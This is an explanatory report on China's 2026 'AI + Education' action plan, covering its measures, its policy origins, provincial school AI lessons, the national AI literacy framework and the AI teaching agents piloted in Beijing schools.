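# China's "AI Plus Education" action plan of April 2026

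## What the plan is and how it came about

The "AI + Education" Action Plan (“人工智能+教育”行动计划, or "AI Plus Education" in English-language state media) sets out how the Chinese central government wants schools, universities and adult education to adopt artificial intelligence by 2030. It covers AI as a subject for everyone to learn and as a tool for teaching, exams, research and running schools. The Ministry of Education led the five government bodies that issued the plan in April 2026. The other four were the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Data Administration.

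The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) is dated 2 April 2026. The ministry generated the web record on 8 April and posted the text on 10 April. All three dates come from the English edition by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Reports that give 8 April are probably using the date of the web record. The public first heard of the plan on 10 April, when the ministry presented it at a press conference and Xinhua, the state news agency, published an English summary, *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026).

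### Schools, examinations and the national platform

Chinese children must attend school for nine years, from about age six to fifteen. They spend six years in primary and three in junior secondary education, according to *Education at scale* (2025) by the state broadcaster CGTN. At the end of grade 9, pupils sit the zhongkao, the entrance examination for senior high school. At the end of grade 12, those who want a university place sit the gaokao, the national college entrance examination, which had 13.35 million candidates in 2025, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. These two examinations matter so much that the CCP Central Committee and State Council, in their *Outline of the Plan for the Construction of China into an Education Powerhouse* (2025), told officials to correct the attitude of "test scores above all else". The five bodies behind the AI plan also list exam-oriented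 "rat races" among the harms schools should guard against.

The plan prescribes AI lessons for primary and secondary schools, so the relevant number of pupils is the "almost 200 million" given in Reuters's *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) gives "more than 220 million" for what it calls the basic education system. Kindergartens explain most of the difference. The education ministry's statistical bulletin for 2025, *2025年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), records 156.9 million pupils in grades 1 to 9 and 32.3 million children in kindergarten. Reuters's figure fits grades 1 to 12, with some 40 million pupils in the senior secondary years, and Xinhua's fits the same grades plus kindergartens. The deputy education minister, Wang Jiayi, counted the same groups to reach 230 million in September 2025, in GMT8 Press's *Ministry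 of Education* (2025). (CSET's translators define basic education as schooling up to grade 9, but that would give at most 189 million, so it cannot be what Xinhua meant.) The education minister, Huai Jinpeng, used a third figure, about 280 million, which also includes universities, in Xinhua's *China delivering world's largest high-quality education system* (2026).

Much of the plan depends on the National Smart Education Platform, a free website that the ministry launched in 2022. Man, in *The silicon blackboard*, a feature for Macao Magazine, describes it as a nationwide source of courses, textbooks and interactive materials. In 2025 the ministry released "version 2.0", which added AI functions, including a section where teachers and students can try out AI tools. One of these is an AI agent that adapts schoolwork to the individual pupil. An agent is software that carries out a task of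 several steps, such as marking homework and then proposing exercises. It runs on a large model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text or other data. The five bodies want rural and remote schools to use the platform to offer AI courses, and they want the best education agents to be available to everyone on it.

### The 2030 goals and the sixteen measures

The plan is eleven pages long in CSET's edition and has six parts. Part I gives the aims for 2030. By then, an AI education system should cover every stage of schooling, the rest of society should have general AI education, and the country should be training more and better AI specialists. A lasting arrangement should be in place to raise the whole population's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge, skills, habits of thought and values people need to understand AI and use it sensibly. Teaching, research and administration should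 have gone through "systemic transformation". Schools should have a stock of proven applications that others can copy, and China's version of smart education should be among the most influential in the world.

The plan sets no threshold for any of these aims. By 2030, integration of AI and education is to have "basically taken shape" and "a number of" good applications are to exist, so the ministries that wrote the aims will have wide latitude in judging whether the country has met them. Only the aim of world influence has an existing ranking, the Global Digital Education Development Index, which China itself publishes and the plan does not adopt as a target. The news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) reported in December 2025 that China rose on this index from 24th place in 2023 to 9th in 2024 and 6th in 2025.

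Parts II to V contain sixteen numbered measures in four groups, which concern people, uses, infrastructure and surrounding conditions.

| Group | No. | Field | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | Primary and secondary pupils | AI courses in local curricula, with aims and lesson time for each stage; support for rural schools |
| People | 2 | University students | AI as a basic course for all; new and redesigned majors |
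| People | 3 | Vocational students | Modernised majors; training designed jointly with companies |
| People | 4 | The general public | Open courses, short credentials, retraining |
| People | 5 | Teachers | A literacy standard, training and assessment; AI in the qualification examination |
| Uses | 6 | Learning | AI study companions; student digital records; large models for ideological and political education |
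| Uses | 7 | Teaching | Lesson preparation, marking and tutoring; analysis of classroom behaviour |
| Uses | 8 | Administration | AI in setting, invigilating and marking examinations; forecasts of population and labour demand; safety alerts on campus |
| Uses | 9 | Research | Scientific agents; automated laboratories |
| Infrastructure | 10 | Shared foundations | Computing power, data, and education large models developed under state direction |
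| Infrastructure | 11 | Applications | Upgrade of the national platform; a national base for trying out products; pilot projects |
| Infrastructure | 12 | Learning spaces | Digital textbooks, online courses with AI functions, virtual experiments |
| Conditions | 13 | Studies of AI in education | Social experiments, ethics, long-term investment |
| Conditions | 14 | Support | Standards, technical staff, funding from several sources |
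| Conditions | 15 | Cooperation abroad | Conferences, shared courses and models, work through UNESCO |
| Conditions | 16 | Safety | Review of large models; rules for devices; protection against fraud, cheating and leaks |

A single paragraph of the plan often contains several very different programmes. Measure 6, the best example, begins with AI study companions and large models for ideological and political education (the compulsory teaching of the Communist Party's doctrine and values). It also introduces the student digital record, a continuing electronic file on a pupil's abilities and interests that software would use to adjust what the pupil studies next. It then covers rural schools, the promotion of standard Chinese and devices for children with disabilities.

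The plan's verbs give some idea of how firm each intention is. In the Chinese original (教育部, 2026), schools are to "offer" AI courses, in full and in sufficient number, and the authorities are to "build" the digital records. For human-machine teaching, in which an AI system takes over part of a lesson while the teacher directs it, the verb is "explore" (探索) in measure 7 but "build" (构建) in measure 12. The plan calls for "pilot" work (试点) on digital textbooks, and the five bodies only "encourage" (鼓励) teachers to bring AI into other subjects. CSET's translator adds "shall" to nearly all of these verbs, so the English reads more like a statute than the Chinese does.

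Measure 13 includes a programme that was already under way. At the press conference, Zhou Dawang, head of the ministry's department of science, technology and informatization, said the ministry was tracking on the order of 100,000 people over the long term to assess how AI affects traditional teaching. 陈 (2026) reported this for Huanqiu in *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*. The ministry is extending AI to the whole school system while its study of the effects continues.

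### Where the plan came from

China had been digitising its schools for about fifteen years before the plan. Man traces the effort to a programme for 2011 to 2020 and a second one that began in 2018. The two programmes brought broadband, interactive whiteboards and digital textbooks into classrooms. Xinhua reports that every primary and secondary school had an internet connection by 2020.

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Notice on Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), which the ministry's general office signed on 18 November 2024, made AI a task for all schools. It deals almost entirely with AI as a subject to learn. Children in the lower primary grades should get a feel for the technology, those in upper primary and junior high school should understand and apply it, and senior high school pupils should use it to make things in projects.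 The notice also sets the clearest target of these documents, to "basically universalize" AI education in primary and secondary schools by 2030. The April 2026 plan includes speeding up this universal provision, but measure 1 gives no year for it.

The plan's opening sentence cites two documents from higher authorities as its basis. One is the education powerhouse outline, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published in January 2025 as a programme for all of education up to 2035. One of its 38 points is devoted to AI. There the leadership asked for large AI models for education, digital literacy standards for teachers and students, and systems of evaluation and policymaking that draw on big data and AI. Other parts of the outline include the national education data centre and the platform for matching graduates to jobs, which both reappear in the AI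 plan.

The other is a set of "opinions", a standard type of Chinese policy document, on the "AI+" initiative. The State Council (2025) issued it in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare (which includes education), government and international cooperation. The council wanted AI in "all elements and processes" of teaching, with study companions and virtual teachers, and a shift from passing on knowledge to building ability. In a passage on talent, it also asked for AI education at all academic levels and general AI education throughout society. The April plan's 2030 goal repeats this last phrase almost word for word.

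Between the two, in April 2025, the education ministry and eight other departments issued opinions on digital education. Wuhan University's *China issues guidelines to accelerate education digitalization* (2025) summarises them as a scheme, centred on the national platform, to connect resources for schools, vocational colleges, universities and adult learners. A policy digest from a provincial research institute, 山东省教育科学研究院's *教育改革资讯* (2026), shows that the departments were already calling for new "AI + education" uses, orderly pilots and faster work on large AI models for education a year before the plan of that name.

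The 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's general programme for 2026 to 2030, came last and has the same end date as the action plan. Under it, AI is to change how schools teach and enter "every element, stage and scenario of education", in Xinhua's paraphrase. The first part of the action plan uses nearly the same wording. AI has appeared in the five-year plans since the 13th, a decade ago, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026).

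Because the plan inherits so much of its wording, it is new mainly in scope and detail. The 2024 notice was about lessons for schoolchildren, whereas the 2026 plan covers every learner from primary school to retirement and gives as much space to using AI as a tool as to teaching it as a subject. The plan also makes some general aims specific. The outline had a line on using information technology to reform examinations, which the plan develops into using AI to write essay questions, assemble papers, invigilate and mark. In 2024 the ministry wanted localities to recruit and train AI teachers, and it now wants AI included in the qualification examination for teachers in general.

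Officials stress practice more than documents. Zhou told the press conference that the plan grew out of an AI-in-education campaign the ministry began in 2024, the 2025 upgrade of the national platform, and pilots in more than 30 provinces, cities and universities, as 陈 reported. 环球网 had earlier given a longer list: seven eastern provinces, twenty cities in central and western China and eighteen universities, along with 509 schools that serve as bases for AI education. These figures measure participation, and neither account includes a measured result from the pilots as a whole. Zhou's statement that they supplied "valuable experience" is the ministry's assessment of its own programme.

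### How it reaches a school

The plan is attached to a notice (通知), a circular that Chinese ministries use to instruct the offices below them. The notice itself is one sentence telling recipients to implement the plan conscientiously. No legislature voted on the plan, and it creates no offences or penalties. It contains no budget, and the five bodies ask only for a mix of public, university, social and company funds under government leadership. Apart from the year 2030, the plan contains almost no numbers, whereas the documents above it do. The State Council's "AI+" opinions set adoption rates for smart devices and agents of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030, and the education outline commits the state to spending more than 4 per cent of GDP on education.

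Under Part VI, education departments coordinate the work, development and reform departments support suitable projects, science departments arrange the research, and the industry and data authorities handle open-source software and data exchange. The rest depends on localities and schools, which must write "AI + Education" into their development plans and draw up implementation plans suited to their circumstances. This is the only sentence in the Chinese text that uses the ordinary word for "must" (要). Localities even set their own lesson hours under measure 1, with only guidance from the central government.

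Several provinces had already issued their own plans following the earlier documents. In August 2025, Shandong's education department and five other departments issued a programme of ten actions for AI in schools, to run for three to five years. According to a digest from the Shandong Academy of Educational Sciences (山东省教育科学研究院), the province designs the system, cities plan, counties carry it out in their own way, and schools experiment. In October 2025, Hunan's government adopted a plan for the whole "AI+" initiative, made its education department responsible for the teaching part, and chose Changsha and Zhuzhou for deeper pilots. Jiangsu has an action plan for 2025 to 2027.

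In November 2026 Reuters reviewed the provincial "AI+ education" blueprints and found that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities had binding plans. Mainland China has 31 governments at this level, so the figure is probably fourteen or fifteen. Shandong and Jiangsu started too early for all of these plans to be a response to the April plan. The contents vary a good deal. Shanghai sets a minimum amount of lesson time, while Beijing's city government wants 100 demonstration schools and the use of AI in monitoring pupils' health. Ted Mo Chen of the education technology company ClassIn told Reuters that "implementation is all over the place" and that few of the schools he had visited had worked AI into the curriculum effectively.

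Short of penalties, the central government can inspect and assess. The 2024 notice told local education departments to include AI education in their regular assessments of schools, and raised the possibility of assessing pupils' AI literacy as well. On 30 November 2026, Xinhua reported that the ministry had issued a framework to include AI literacy in education quality assessment and student evaluation nationwide. A ministry official warned local authorities not to turn the requirements into new exam-style criteria, because that would add to pupils' workload. But Reuters had found two weeks earlier that Ningxia and Gansu planned to put AI literacy directly into high-stakes school entrance examinations by 2027.

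## AI lessons for every pupil: Beijing, Shanghai and the national framework

Under measure 1 of the plan, primary and secondary schools are to offer AI courses as part of the local curriculum. In China, the education ministry sets the national courses, such as Chinese, mathematics and information technology. Provinces and cities add local courses, and each school can add some of its own. Because AI is a local course, provinces and cities decide what pupils should learn at each stage, what the lessons contain and how many there are, with no national minimum.

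According to Xinhua, the measure also aims to integrate AI into other subjects and extend it into after-school programmes and practical activities. The Chinese Ministry of Education had already described these channels in its notice *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024). The ministry listed information technology, science and labour education among the subjects that should include AI, and told schools to plan these subjects and the after-school sessions together so that pupils would not study the same material twice. It also suggested AI festivals, exhibitions and debates, and visits to university and company laboratories. For rural schools, it proposed cross-subject themed lessons or online courses.

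Some cities introduced AI lessons years before the plan. *From primary to high schools, students showcase AI-powered projects* (Liang, 2026) reports that Guangzhou began citywide lessons in 2022, Shenzhen in 2023 and Shanghai in 2024. Beijing followed in the autumn of 2025.

### The two guides of May 2025

教育部 (the Ministry of Education) promised national guidelines on general AI education in its 2024 notice. An expert committee on school teaching under the ministry issued them in May 2025. The guidelines cover what pupils should learn, and a second guide issued with them covers how pupils may use generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures on request.

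| Stage | General AI education | Use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school (ages 6 to 12) | Interest and basic awareness, mostly from trying the technology out | Pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own; teachers may use it in class |
| Junior high school (12 to 15) | How the technology works, and basic applications | Pupils may explore, in moderation, whether generated content is logical |
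| Senior high school (15 to 18) | Systems thinking and creative projects | Pupils may use it for inquiry-based learning, drawing on the technical principles |

The committee forbids pupils of any age to submit copied AI output as homework or exam answers. Teachers may not let AI take over their teaching role, and they may not enter exam questions or personal data into AI tools.

The ban for primary pupils is the strictest of these rules, and children seem to break it routinely. Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) opens with Mo Ziqing, a sixth-grade pupil at a primary school in Shenyang, who checks her mathematics with Doubao, a popular general chatbot. Unless an adult sits with her, she is breaking the rule the committee set a year earlier. The state news agency nevertheless presents her as a sensible user, because she tries each problem herself first.

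Like Mo, over 60 per cent of primary and secondary pupils in a 2025 survey had used AI, according to *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (唐 and 刘, 2026) in the newspaper Guangming Daily. The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces and cities. *中小学生AI素养培育要强调人类主导* (李, 2026), an editorial in the business news outlet Yicai, reports from the same survey that over 70 per cent used AI to help with homework, a share that can only refer to the pupils who had used AI. About half of the parents saw changes for the worse after their children used AI for homework, most often a weaker ability to solve problems alone.

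Cai Ke, a professor at Minzu University of China, told 唐 and 刘 that schools are increasingly unable to control such use and that a blanket ban could drive it further out of sight. Cai would prefer schools to decide how far pupils may use AI, who judges this and what record they keep of the process. The ministry's newer framework, discussed below, tends towards the same approach. Neither the notice introducing the framework nor the official account of its background mentions the May 2025 rules.

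### Eight lessons in Beijing, thirty in Shanghai

Beijing requires at least eight class hours of AI education per academic year for primary and secondary pupils, according to Xinhua. Shanghai's minimum is 30 hours a year per grade, according to Reuters in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*.

A class hour is one timetabled lesson. The ministry's 2022 curriculum plan for grades 1 to 9 sets its length at 40 minutes in primary school and 45 in junior high. The plan also sets 35 weeks of new teaching a year (33 in grade 9), with 26 lessons a week in grades 1 and 2, 30 in grades 3 to 6 and 34 in grades 7 to 9. That gives a pupil 910 to 1,190 lessons a year, depending on the grade.

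Reuters writes "hours", which could mean clock hours but more likely means class hours, since Chinese curriculum documents count in class hours and English-language reports often shorten the term. Class hours also fit a weekly timetable better. One lesson a week for 35 weeks is enough for 30 class hours but not for 30 clock hours, which would take 40 to 45 lessons. The table gives both readings.

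| Rule | Lessons a year | Clock hours a year | Lessons a month | Share of timetable, grades 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 8 class hours | 8 | 5⅓ to 6 | 1 | 0.7 to 0.9% |
| Shanghai, if 30 class hours | 30 | 20 to 22½ | just under 4 | 2.5 to 3.3% |
| Shanghai, if 30 clock hours | 40 to 45 | 30 | 5 to 6 | 3.4 to 4.9% |

Even on the lower reading, Shanghai requires almost four times as many AI lessons as Beijing. Over nine years of compulsory schooling, the minimums add up to 270 lessons in Shanghai and 72 in Beijing, out of about 9,500 in total. The 2022 curriculum plan sets aside 1 to 3 per cent of lesson time for information technology. Beijing's minimum for AI is below that range, and Shanghai's is near the top of it.

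Neither rule necessarily means extra lessons. Beijing lets schools teach AI as a separate course or within information technology and science, and the ministry's 2024 instruction to avoid overlap is consistent with this. A school that already spends eight information technology lessons a year on AI could meet Beijing's rule without changing its timetable. The required hours are therefore a better measure of a city's commitment to the subject than of how much new teaching its pupils receive.

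### What pupils do in the lessons

In December 2025, Zheng Xudong sorted school AI courses into three types in China Education Daily, the newspaper of the Ministry of Education (教育部). In an experience course, pupils try out AI products. In a general course, they learn the concepts and principles behind those products, and in an extension course they use AI on real problems. Zheng found the experience course to be the most common but thought its appeal was short-lived, because children who enjoy a talking robot once or twice will get bored of it over six years of primary school. Zheng also wanted schools to teach the mathematics and science behind AI, because AI products change so fast that much of the material is out of date before it reaches a course.

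Many of the lessons that Chinese media describe use AI inside another subject. Xinhua reports two examples. At a primary school in Shenyang where classes share a handful of tablets, Cao Wanying, who teaches Chinese, asked pupils to generate pictures of Zhuge Liang, the strategist in the classic novel *The Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. To get a convincing picture, the children had to discuss Zhuge's looks, clothes and historical setting. Lu Yuxiao, who teaches English, used an image generator's mistaken drawing of a character called Kitty as a cat to explain the limits of what a machine understands. Cao's pupils mainly learned about the novel, while Lu's learned something about AI, though a city counting lesson hours might well count the two alike.

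Older pupils can do more with the same idea. In September 2026, Yang Junfeng and Zhao Yidan described a senior high school project on wasted canteen food in the Ministry of Education's newspaper. The information technology teacher asked an AI system to explain the waste, then had groups of pupils look for faults in the explanation. They soon noticed that it focused on obvious causes, such as pupils disliking the food, and left out meal times, how well the dishes kept warm and tray design. Yang and Zhao think this works far better than telling pupils that AI makes mistakes. They also suggest that pupils fill in a three-column table before using an AI tool, listing what they already know, what they still have to solve and what AI could help with. Afterwards, pupils would record what they asked, what they changed and why.

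Such a project could easily use up the eight lessons Beijing requires each year. A school that teaches only the minimum has to choose between one in-depth project and a series of short demonstrations, and Zheng's observation suggests that many choose the demonstrations.

The most impressive work comes from selected pupils. Liang reported on an AI forum in Beijing in June 2026 at which seven pupils showed working projects. Jin Yihong, a primary pupil from Shanghai who cannot yet type well, gave an AI spoken instructions to build a racing game for people with limited mobility. A team from Hunan had made an assistant that teaches visually impaired women to apply make-up. Lu Yu of Beijing Normal University, secretary-general of the capital's expert committee on AI education in schools, told the newspaper that China needs both programmes for the most talented pupils and lessons for everybody.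 The forum is evidence for the talent programmes, but an ordinary class with one AI lesson a month is unlikely to produce similar work.

### The literacy framework of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, schools had a plan, two guides and a variety of local rules, but no agreed account of what pupils should ultimately be able to do. An official of the ministry's basic education department acknowledged this in an interview with 焦 (2026), *教育部基础教育司负责人就《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》答记者问*, saying that localities were working with unclear aims, vague requirements for each stage and little to base their teaching on. Some had filled the gap themselves, including Guangdong, which had its own literacy frameworks for teachers and pupils and its own curriculum guideline.

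The ministry responded with the AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary School Students (2026 edition). Its general office signed the accompanying notice on 17 November and released it on 30 November, as 微言教育's *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (2026) shows. The framework's core idea is "human leadership in human-machine collaboration". It divides AI literacy into four areas with twelve indicators, which 唐 and 刘 list in full.

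| Area | Indicators | What the ministry wants from pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 1. Putting people first<br>2. Sustainable development | Keep people in charge; consider fairness, the environment and later generations |
| Knowledge | 3. Basic principles of AI<br>4. AI and the development of society | Know the main concepts, how the technology works and where its limits are; understand what it may bring to people's lives |
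| Skills | 5. Defining and breaking down problems<br>6. Interacting with and guiding AI<br>7. Screening and evaluating content<br>8. Reflecting on practice and improving it | Turn a real problem into tasks AI can help with; ask clearly; check the result; review the work |
| Thinking | 9. Computational thinking<br>10. Systems thinking<br>11. Critical thinking<br>12. Innovative thinking | Analyse the effects of AI from several sides; spot ethical and safety risks; find new solutions |

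The four skills follow the stages of a piece of work done with AI, and the canteen project would use all of them. Values come first in the document. The Ministry of Education requires pupils to understand that people should make the final decision on key matters and take responsibility for it, and that AI cannot replace human thinking, judgement and choice. In the interview with Jiao, the official said pupils should protect their own privacy and respect other people's, respect intellectual property, and not treat AI output as an authoritative answer. The official also wanted them neither to believe that technology can do everything nor to fear it.

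The Ministry of Education gives 36 descriptions, one for each indicator at primary, junior high and senior high school. Primary pupils should gain experience, a first understanding and basic awareness of AI. Junior high pupils should understand and apply AI, practise working with it and develop a sense of how to use it responsibly. Senior high pupils should take on complex tasks, evaluate AI systematically, create something new and consider the technology's effects from several points of view.

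This progression is slightly slower than the 2024 version, in which pupils began to understand and apply AI in the upper primary grades. The emphasis is now on experience throughout primary school, and pupils apply AI later. The change fits the ministry's caution about young children and generative AI, but it also makes Zheng's complaint more pressing, because six years is a long time to spend mainly on experience.

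The framework also plays a part in evaluation, where the ministry has become firmer. In 2024 it wanted officials to "explore" including AI literacy in pupil evaluation. In the new notice, according to 微言教育, it instructs all localities to include AI literacy in two existing systems. The authorities use education quality assessment to judge schools and districts, and comprehensive quality evaluation to record each pupil's conduct, activities and achievements beyond exam marks. Localities must also monitor AI literacy regularly.

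The ministry encourages performance-based assessment, in which a pupil works on a realistic problem, analyses a case or completes a task with an AI system, and the teacher considers both the process and the result. The ministry prefers this to a written paper partly because values and ways of thinking are hard to test in writing. For example, a pupil could write that people should make the final decision but still accept whatever a chatbot suggests.

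### AI literacy in entrance examinations

In the interview with 焦, the ministry official warned against new exam-style criteria. That conflicts with plans by Ningxia and Gansu, in north-west China, to include AI in their entrance examinations by 2027. The exam is most likely the zhongkao, for entry to senior high school, because provinces and cities organise it themselves. They have much less freedom to add a subject to the gaokao, the university entrance exam.

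The two positions are hard to reconcile. Once AI literacy earns marks towards a place at a good senior high school, parents and schools will prepare children for the test, whatever its form. A practical task would suit the Ministry of Education's method better than a written paper, but pupils can rehearse a practical task too. Xiong Zhang, a professor at Beihang University, said the ministry's framework should help schools avoid turning AI education into a contest for higher scores, or reducing it to programming drills or operating tools. Programming and operating tools are also the easiest parts of AI literacy to examine.

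Still, the provinces are not openly defying the ministry, since their plans came before the warning and they have time to change them. The warning is also weaker than it may seem from the headlines. It comes from an official's answers to journalists, and the notice itself does not ban exams on AI literacy. 李 takes the official to mean that assessment should focus on overall literacy and sound use, and not try to be exhaustive or ahead of its time. A province could accept that reading and keep its exam.

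The ministry's own scheme could also let AI literacy influence admission to senior high school, even where no exam includes it. Since a reform it began in 2016, the ministry has wanted these schools to select pupils by their zhongkao results combined with their comprehensive quality evaluation, and the scheme makes AI literacy part of that evaluation. The size of this influence will depend on local rules, and in many places exam marks decide nearly everything. But ambitious families will have a reason to collect AI projects and certificates.

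An exam would protect the time set aside for AI lessons. Because the zhongkao and gaokao matter so much, schools are tempted to give time for untested subjects to tested ones, and one AI lesson a month is easy to give up. An exam would also oblige poorer schools to teach the subject properly, but it would penalise their pupils if the lessons were bad, which is a real danger while trained teachers are scarce. On balance, the ministry's caution seems right for 2027, when most pupils taking the zhongkao will have had only a year or two of regular AI lessons.

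### Can anyone measure AI literacy?

Reuters published its investigation, *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, on 16 November 2026, a day before the ministry signed the notice. It concluded that China had no standard framework for measuring AI literacy and that schools were left to experiment. Selena Guo of the research firm China Policy said more narrowly that mature and widely used scoring guides for compulsory schooling "are still being built".

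There had been some attempts to assess students' AI abilities, but none gave China a common measure. In January 2026 the China Software Industry Association, a trade body independent of the Ministry of Education, issued a standard for assessing teenagers' ability to apply AI and innovate with it. It is a "group standard", the Chinese term for a standard written by an association, and schools don't have to use it. Researchers have also proposed models, including one in *AI core competencies evaluation for elementary and secondary school students* (2026), a paper for the annual conference of the American Society for Engineering Education.

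The ministry's framework addresses half of the complaint by setting a national definition of AI literacy and describing what to expect at each stage. Cai Ke calls it a common yardstick for courses, textbooks, teacher training and monitoring. But to compare two pupils, or the same pupil in two different years, a teacher also needs a task, rules for scoring it and an idea of what is good enough for the age. The ministry's notice supplies none of these and leaves assessment to localities and schools.

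In comments on the Ministry of Education's framework, Cai says regions should build banks of tasks with scoring rules until they have a set of tools for every stage. Cai also wants schools to ask pupils for outlines, drafts and revision notes, so that teachers can see how the work developed, and wants teachers to question pupils about their work in class and have them defend it aloud. These methods address the most awkward problem in assessing AI literacy, that a pupil may have done little of the work behind a polished result. But they take a lot of teachers' time, and two teachers may well judge the same project differently.

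The wording on monitoring is also ambiguous. The ministry wants monitoring by stage and by 层级 (tier or level). Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) translates this as "proficiency levels", which somebody would have to define, but the word could equally mean tiers of administration. If each province builds its own tasks and levels, Shanghai and Gansu could both report that their pupils are AI-literate, and nobody would know whether the results were comparable.

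One solution would be a national test on a sample of pupils. China already has a programme of this kind, the National Compulsory Education Quality Monitoring, which tests pupils in grades 4 and 8 in selected counties. The results are used to judge the system, and no child receives a mark that counts for admission. In 2024 the Chinese Ministry of Education proposed to explore adding AI literacy to the programme. The new notice does not mention it by name. Using it would give the ministry comparable figures before 2030 and would fit its warning about exams much better than the plans of Ningxia and Gansu do.

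## AI before, during and after class: schools in Beijing's Xicheng District

Measure 7 of the plan covers a teacher's work on a lesson, from preparation to homework. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its four partners want schools to use "intelligent teaching systems" before, during and after class. CGTN's *China to include AI in teacher exams and transform education system* (2026) summarizes the purpose as improving efficiency and reducing teachers' workload.

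Before class, the software analyses what pupils already know. It then generates teaching materials in several media, suggests improvements to the lesson plan and simulates the lesson. The five bodies do not explain the simulation. It could mean a large model that plays a pupil and asks the questions a class might ask, so that the teacher can rehearse the answers. During class, an AI system takes part in the teaching, while pupils do virtual experiments and get individual feedback. After class, AI marks homework, answers questions and tutors. (Measure 7 also provides for software that analyses how people behave in class.)

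Measure 6 adds "intelligent learning companions", which serve pupils directly. The five bodies ask developers to create these companions and to promote pupils' all-round development, but do not define the term. Beijing has commissioned a family of agents called Jingwa (京娃, roughly "Beijing kid"). One advises pupils on their studies and another acts as a health coach. Beijing Daily reported in August 2026 that schools were trying out several of them. Companies sell similar products to families. Li Xiling, who runs the hardware business of the education company Zuoyebang, told People's Daily Online that the company's study device traces a wrong answer to a weak point in the pupil's knowledge and draws up a study plan.

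An AI companion for primary pupils must also comply with the May 2025 ban on their using open-ended AI alone. Set exercises with prepared explanations would be allowed, but unsupervised, open-ended conversations with a chatbot would not.

### The Xicheng pilots

Xicheng is a district in central Beijing with some of the city's most sought-after schools. Xinhua reported that its authorities worked with universities and technology companies to put AI agents, each built for a particular job, into dozens of pilot schools. In July 2026 the district published a list of AI uses for its schools, including lesson preparation and teaching-assistant machines, according to People's Daily Online.

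Before a mathematics lesson at Beijing No. 13 High School, an AI agent processes several weeks of data on each pupil's class participation, homework and quiz results. It looks for gaps that much of the class shares and for each pupil's strengths and weaknesses. Xinhua reports that within minutes it proposes question sequences for different levels and homework for each pupil, which teachers revise before use. Liu Zihan, a teacher there, said that meeting each pupil's needs used to be very difficult and that the system now provides a diagnostic profile of every pupil.

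Teachers at No. 13 also use AI to find examples. Before a lesson on citizens' rights and responsibilities, Zhang Meiya used the system to prepare case studies closer to pupils' lives, such as privacy disputes over smart-home devices.

Dong Yue, who teaches programming at Beijing No. 35 High School, used to read every pupil's code line by line. The agent now makes the first assessment within minutes. Programming is unusually well suited to this because a computer can run the program and compare its output with the correct output. Other schoolwork cannot be tested this way, and educators told Xinhua that current systems may misjudge travel essays and the reasoning in some mathematics problems. They also said that different AI platforms sometimes cannot exchange data.

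Neither of Xinhua's two reports on these schools includes test results or figures on how often teachers at No. 13 change the exercises the agent proposes. Those figures would help in judging the agent, although if teachers change almost nothing, either the exercises are very good or the review is a formality.

Most of the work in these examples happens before or after the lesson. A casebook that the Beijing Digital Education Centre, a city agency, helped compile in July 2025 includes a case of AI used during a lesson at another Beijing school, the Experimental School affiliated to Beijing Institute of Technology. Fourth-grade pupils worked in groups, arranging cards on a table, to find the quickest way to make tea for a guest. They could cut the job from 14 minutes to 11 by washing the cups while the water boiled. An AI-generated likeness of the mathematician Hua Luogeng, who popularised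 this kind of planning in China, then answered their questions about its other uses. The pupils had already done the mathematics by then, and the lesson would have worked without the likeness.

### From a mistake to the next exercise

Xinhua describes the data that No. 13's agent uses and the exercises it produces, but not how it gets from one to the other. Such systems usually rely on a map that divides a subject into small skills and shows which depend on others. Developers label every question with the skills it requires. Under measure 11, a national base for testing AI products is to supply maps of pupils' knowledge and abilities as a public good, so that developers would not each have to make their own.

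The following example is invented. Lin, a grade 7 pupil, solves five equations for homework.

| Equation | Skills required | Lin's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 5 = 20 | Solving an equation | 5 | 5 |
| 7x = 4x + 12 | Solving an equation | 4 | 4 |
| 2(x + 3) = 14 | Solving; brackets | 4 | 4 |
| 10 − 2(x − 3) = 2 | Solving; brackets; minus sign before a bracket | 1 | 7 |
| 9 − (x − 4) = 3 | Solving; brackets; minus sign before a bracket | 2 | 10 |

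The labels show that Lin can solve equations and expand brackets but fails whenever there is a minus sign in front of the bracket. This is more informative than a mark of three out of five, which would suggest that Lin is middling at equations.

The system can estimate this as a probability. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent chance that Lin has mastered the minus sign. It assumes that pupils who have mastered a skill get 10 per cent of such questions wrong, and that other pupils get 80 per cent wrong. After Lin's first mistake, the chance falls to (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 11 per cent. After the second, it falls to 1.5 per cent. Researchers call this method Bayesian knowledge tracing, and its full version also allows for pupils learning between questions.

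Lin's wrong answers, 1 and 2, are the ones a pupil would get by forgetting to change the second sign and writing 9 − x − 4 instead of 9 − x + 4. A large model given Lin's working could therefore identify the kind of mistake as well as where it occurred.

The next exercise should cover only the weak skill, for example by asking Lin to simplify 8 − (x − 3). If Lin answers 11 − x, the system can return to full equations. A classmate with five correct answers might get a word problem. The teacher may still overrule the system. If 15 of 40 pupils have made Lin's mistake, explaining the minus sign again to the whole class makes more sense than sending out 15 separate worksheets.

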